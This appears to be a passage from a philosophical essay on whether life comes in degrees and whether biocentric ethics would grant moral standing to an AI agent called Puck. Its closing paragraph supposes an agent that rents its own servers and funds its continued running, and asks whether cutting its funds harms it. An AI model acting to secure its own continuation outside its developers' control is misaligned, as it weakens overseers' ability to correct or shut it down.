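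Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, describes a growing consensus among biologists that no clear line separates the living from the inert, mainly because the leading theories all have life emerging gradually. He considers the objection that we can still recognise green and blue even though they shade into each other. He replies that this proves nothing, because people defined the colours arbitrarily, just as they defined the musical note A as 440 hertz.

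I think the comparison with colours shows only that a blurred boundary doesn't remove the difference between clear cases. A rabbit can be definitely alive even if it's unclear whether a virus is. The comparison doesn't show whether the boundary of life is a fact about nature or a human choice.

Bedau thinks that both continuous scales and sharp divisions separate life from nonlife, but that the most important distinction is continuous. On his theory, life is primarily supple adaptation, which means meeting new challenges in new ways. A population's level of supple adaptation can rise smoothly from zero or fall back to zero. Bedau thinks any threshold above which a population counts as alive is partly arbitrary, because we could just as well choose 17 or 3.14159 as zero.

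He adds that there might be a sharp line in practice. Detecting a very low level of adaptation takes a lot of data, and therefore time. A population might run out of some essential resource and die before anyone had enough data. Life below a certain level would then be undetectable, but the continuum would still exist.

Among individual organisms, however, Bedau thinks a flea is no less alive than a cow, because both are definitely connected in the right way to an adapting population. The borderline cases are things whose connection is unusual. A virus takes part in evolution less independently than other organisms do, and a dormant spore has lost its connection until conditions improve.

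This account's strength is that it explains why people are drawn to both answers. Rennard objects that a system that adapts a little is still clearly different from one that doesn't adapt at all. Zero does seem a less arbitrary place to draw a line than 17. Bedau would reply that no sharp divide separates significantly new challenges and responses from familiar ones, so even the capacity for supple adaptation is a matter of degree. That reply mainly supports vagueness, because it leaves us unsure where the scale begins.

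If Bedau is right, we shouldn't expect individuals to be alive to different degrees. A population or a market could be more or less alive, but a single AI agent would be alive, not alive or a borderline case.

### Degrees now and degrees at the origin of life

Malaterre and Chartier argue against the assumption that everything is either alive or not alive. Scientists who accept this assumption have drawn the line in many places, including at self-copying molecules, networks of chemical reactions, membranes and viruses. Malaterre and Chartier think this disagreement is easier to understand if there is a grey zone of things that do some of what common bacteria do, but less well.

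The claim that things today are alive to different degrees neither implies nor follows from the claim that life originated by degrees. Life could have begun gradually, through a series of partly living things that all died out, leaving only clear cases today. It could also have begun suddenly, with the doubtful cases evolving later from fully living organisms. *Carsonella ruddii*, a bacterium that lives inside insects, may be one such case, since it has lost so many genes that some biologists doubt it is still alive.

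Even if biologists proved that life began gradually, we would still have to examine an AI agent itself to tell whether it is partly alive now.

The weakness of Malaterre and Chartier's argument is that a grey zone doesn't have to contain degrees of life. They acknowledge in a note that its members could be borderline cases, form a third category, or be partly alive, but reply that a strict division into two categories fails in all three cases. That seems right, but a virus would be less alive than a bacterium only in the third case. Their argument is therefore stronger against a sharp boundary than for degrees of life.

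### Could there still be a sharp line?

People who defend a sharp line between life and nonlife can point out that gradual changes sometimes have sudden results, as when water warms steadily and then boils. Malaterre and Chartier cite Marc Lange and Pier Luigi Luisi among those who appeal to this kind of transition, or to the emergence of new properties, to draw the line.

The clearest version of the argument relies on autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. Rennard describes this as an either/or property, because a loop is either closed or not. For example, a network that makes nine of the ten components it needs will stop when it runs out of the tenth.

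One reply is that it isn't obvious which components an organism has to make. People are clearly alive, but they can't make most vitamins and get them from food. Another reply is that lifeless things can pass the test. Rennard counts Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a thin layer of heated liquid, as autopoietic but not alive. A sudden transition isn't enough for life either, since he describes candle flames and vortices as products of the same kind of transition.

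Malaterre considers a different argument for a sharp line. Scientists have found or made relatively few things between simple molecules and bacteria, so a threshold could lie in one of the gaps. He replies that new discoveries might fill that gap too. Some researchers remove genes from bacteria to find the smallest set that can support life, and others try to build lifelike systems from lifeless chemicals. Each intermediate thing they produce leaves less room for a threshold, although Malaterre doesn't rule one out.

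He also points out that the same transition can look sudden or gradual, depending on how we view it. If we arranged everything that exists today in order of complexity, we might see a sudden jump in how alive things are. But the jump could result from slow improvement over a long period, after which the intermediate forms disappeared.

Scientists may still need to draw a line between living and nonliving things for practical purposes, and Malaterre accepts that different fields can draw it in different places. People looking for life on other planets want to avoid announcing it where there is none, while people trying to create life in a laboratory are more concerned about overlooking a very simple living system they have made.

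A sharp line based on self-production would exclude current AI agents. Puck doesn't make the chips it runs on or the weights it uses, so it wouldn't count as alive whether it scored 2 or 6.5 out of 7 on Koshland's list. Someone who holds this view could accept all 23 scores and still deny that they measure life.

*The Dialectic of Life* (2012) argues that these disputes stall because the two sides have no shared method for settling them. It proposes that "life" is a "core-dependent homonym", a word with several senses that all depend on a central one. Aristotle's standard example was "healthy". A diet is healthy because it helps keep a person healthy, but it doesn't have a person's health to a lesser degree. Similarly, something could be alive in a secondary sense without being partly alive.

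### What a middling score would mean for biocentrists

Biocentrists normally use a simple division between living and lifeless things to decide which ones we have duties to. *Consider the Xenobot* reports that environmental ethicists almost unanimously deny that intelligent machines have moral standing, partly because the machines are not alive. That reason becomes less secure if life has a vague boundary or comes in degrees.

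A biocentrist could respond by setting a threshold, such as half of the available points, and giving full moral standing to everything that reaches it and none to anything else. On the strict reading, Puck would just reach this threshold on Farmer and Belin's list, but not on Mayr's or Koshland's. A dry seed, which scores about 3 out of 7 on Koshland's list, would fall short even though it is alive.

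The law often draws a line through a gradual change, as many countries do when they let people vote at 18. A voting age only has to be fair and workable. But biocentrists believe that a living thing has a good of its own whether or not anybody recognises it, so we can't give something a good of its own by drawing a line where it's convenient.

Alternatively, moral weight could rise with the degree of life, so that the good of a system with half as many points as a rabbit would count half as much as the rabbit's. This avoids a sudden jump in moral weight, but it requires weighting the properties to combine them on a single scale. In the invented example, the agent would matter less than half as much as the virus on one weighting and almost 1.8 times as much on the other.

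The number of copies would matter too. If one agent counted for 0.3 of a rabbit, four agents would together outweigh the rabbit, and a company can run thousands. Biocentrists face a similar problem with bacteria, which are fully alive and vastly outnumber rabbits, so they may already have a reason not to add up moral weight this way.

Giving an agent half weight would also be the wrong response to a borderline case. If there is no definite answer to whether an agent is alive, it doesn't follow that the agent has a good that counts half as much. Being half alive also differs from having a 50% chance of being alive. If we thought a box had a 50% chance of containing a rabbit, we would handle it carefully because a whole rabbit might be inside.

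### A good of one's own without a count

Many biocentrists hold that a thing has a good of its own if its organisation is goal-directed, which doesn't require a total score. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, quotes the philosopher Paul Taylor's 1986 description of an organism as "a teleological (goal-directed) centre of life". A tree's roots have the function of absorbing water, which helps the tree survive and grow. Watering the tree is therefore good for it, although it has no feelings or desires.

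On this view, a score in the middle is little evidence of whether something has a good of its own. A dry seed can have one despite a low total, because its organisation is directed towards growing into a plant, while a machine with a much higher total might have none. Taylor thought an organism's goals are original, whereas a machine's are derivative because they come from the purposes of the people who make and use it. Puck's goals come from its developers and its user, so Taylor would presumably say it has no good of its own.

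In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl calls this kind of distinction between organisms and artefacts a "central dogma" of environmental ethics. Organisms that people design are a problem for it because they are both organisms and artefacts. Moosavi describes how John Basl and Ronald Sandler used such cases against Taylor. People breed sheep for their own purposes, but breaking a sheep's legs is still bad for the sheep. Parents can influence what their children want to achieve, but the children's goals are still their own.

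Basl bases a thing's goals on the effects for which past selection favoured it, and he accepts that human selection can count. A chef's knife and Puck therefore both have interests, but Basl doesn't think we owe either of them anything. He asks us to imagine the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artefacts before she dies, and he thinks she has no duty to spare them. He concludes that interests of this kind don't matter morally, even in plants, and therefore rejects biocentrism. On his view, a system with a middling score could have interests, but it would have no more moral standing than the knife.

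Moosavi objects that the example doesn't show why the woman is free to destroy her artefacts. The artefacts might have interests that don't matter, or they might have none. Moosavi also doubts that a history of selection is enough to create interests. In an example she borrows from Bedau, a floating stick brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays there, but staying doesn't benefit it.

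She argues that the case for plants having interests works better if we don't reduce functions to facts about causes and history. She thinks this version can exclude artefacts, though she accepts that it has limits. One difficulty is that a biocentrist would then need another way to tell whether an unfamiliar system has goals of its own.

Goal-directed organisation could also have borderline cases. Suppose an agent began as a company's product but now earned money, rented its own servers and replaced them when they failed. Its developers would have given it its original goals, but its success would now keep it running. Taylor's distinction between original and derivative goals doesn't clearly settle this case. If the agent's goals had become its own, as a child's goals can, then cutting off its funds might be bad for the agent itself, even if it scored only half the points on every list.
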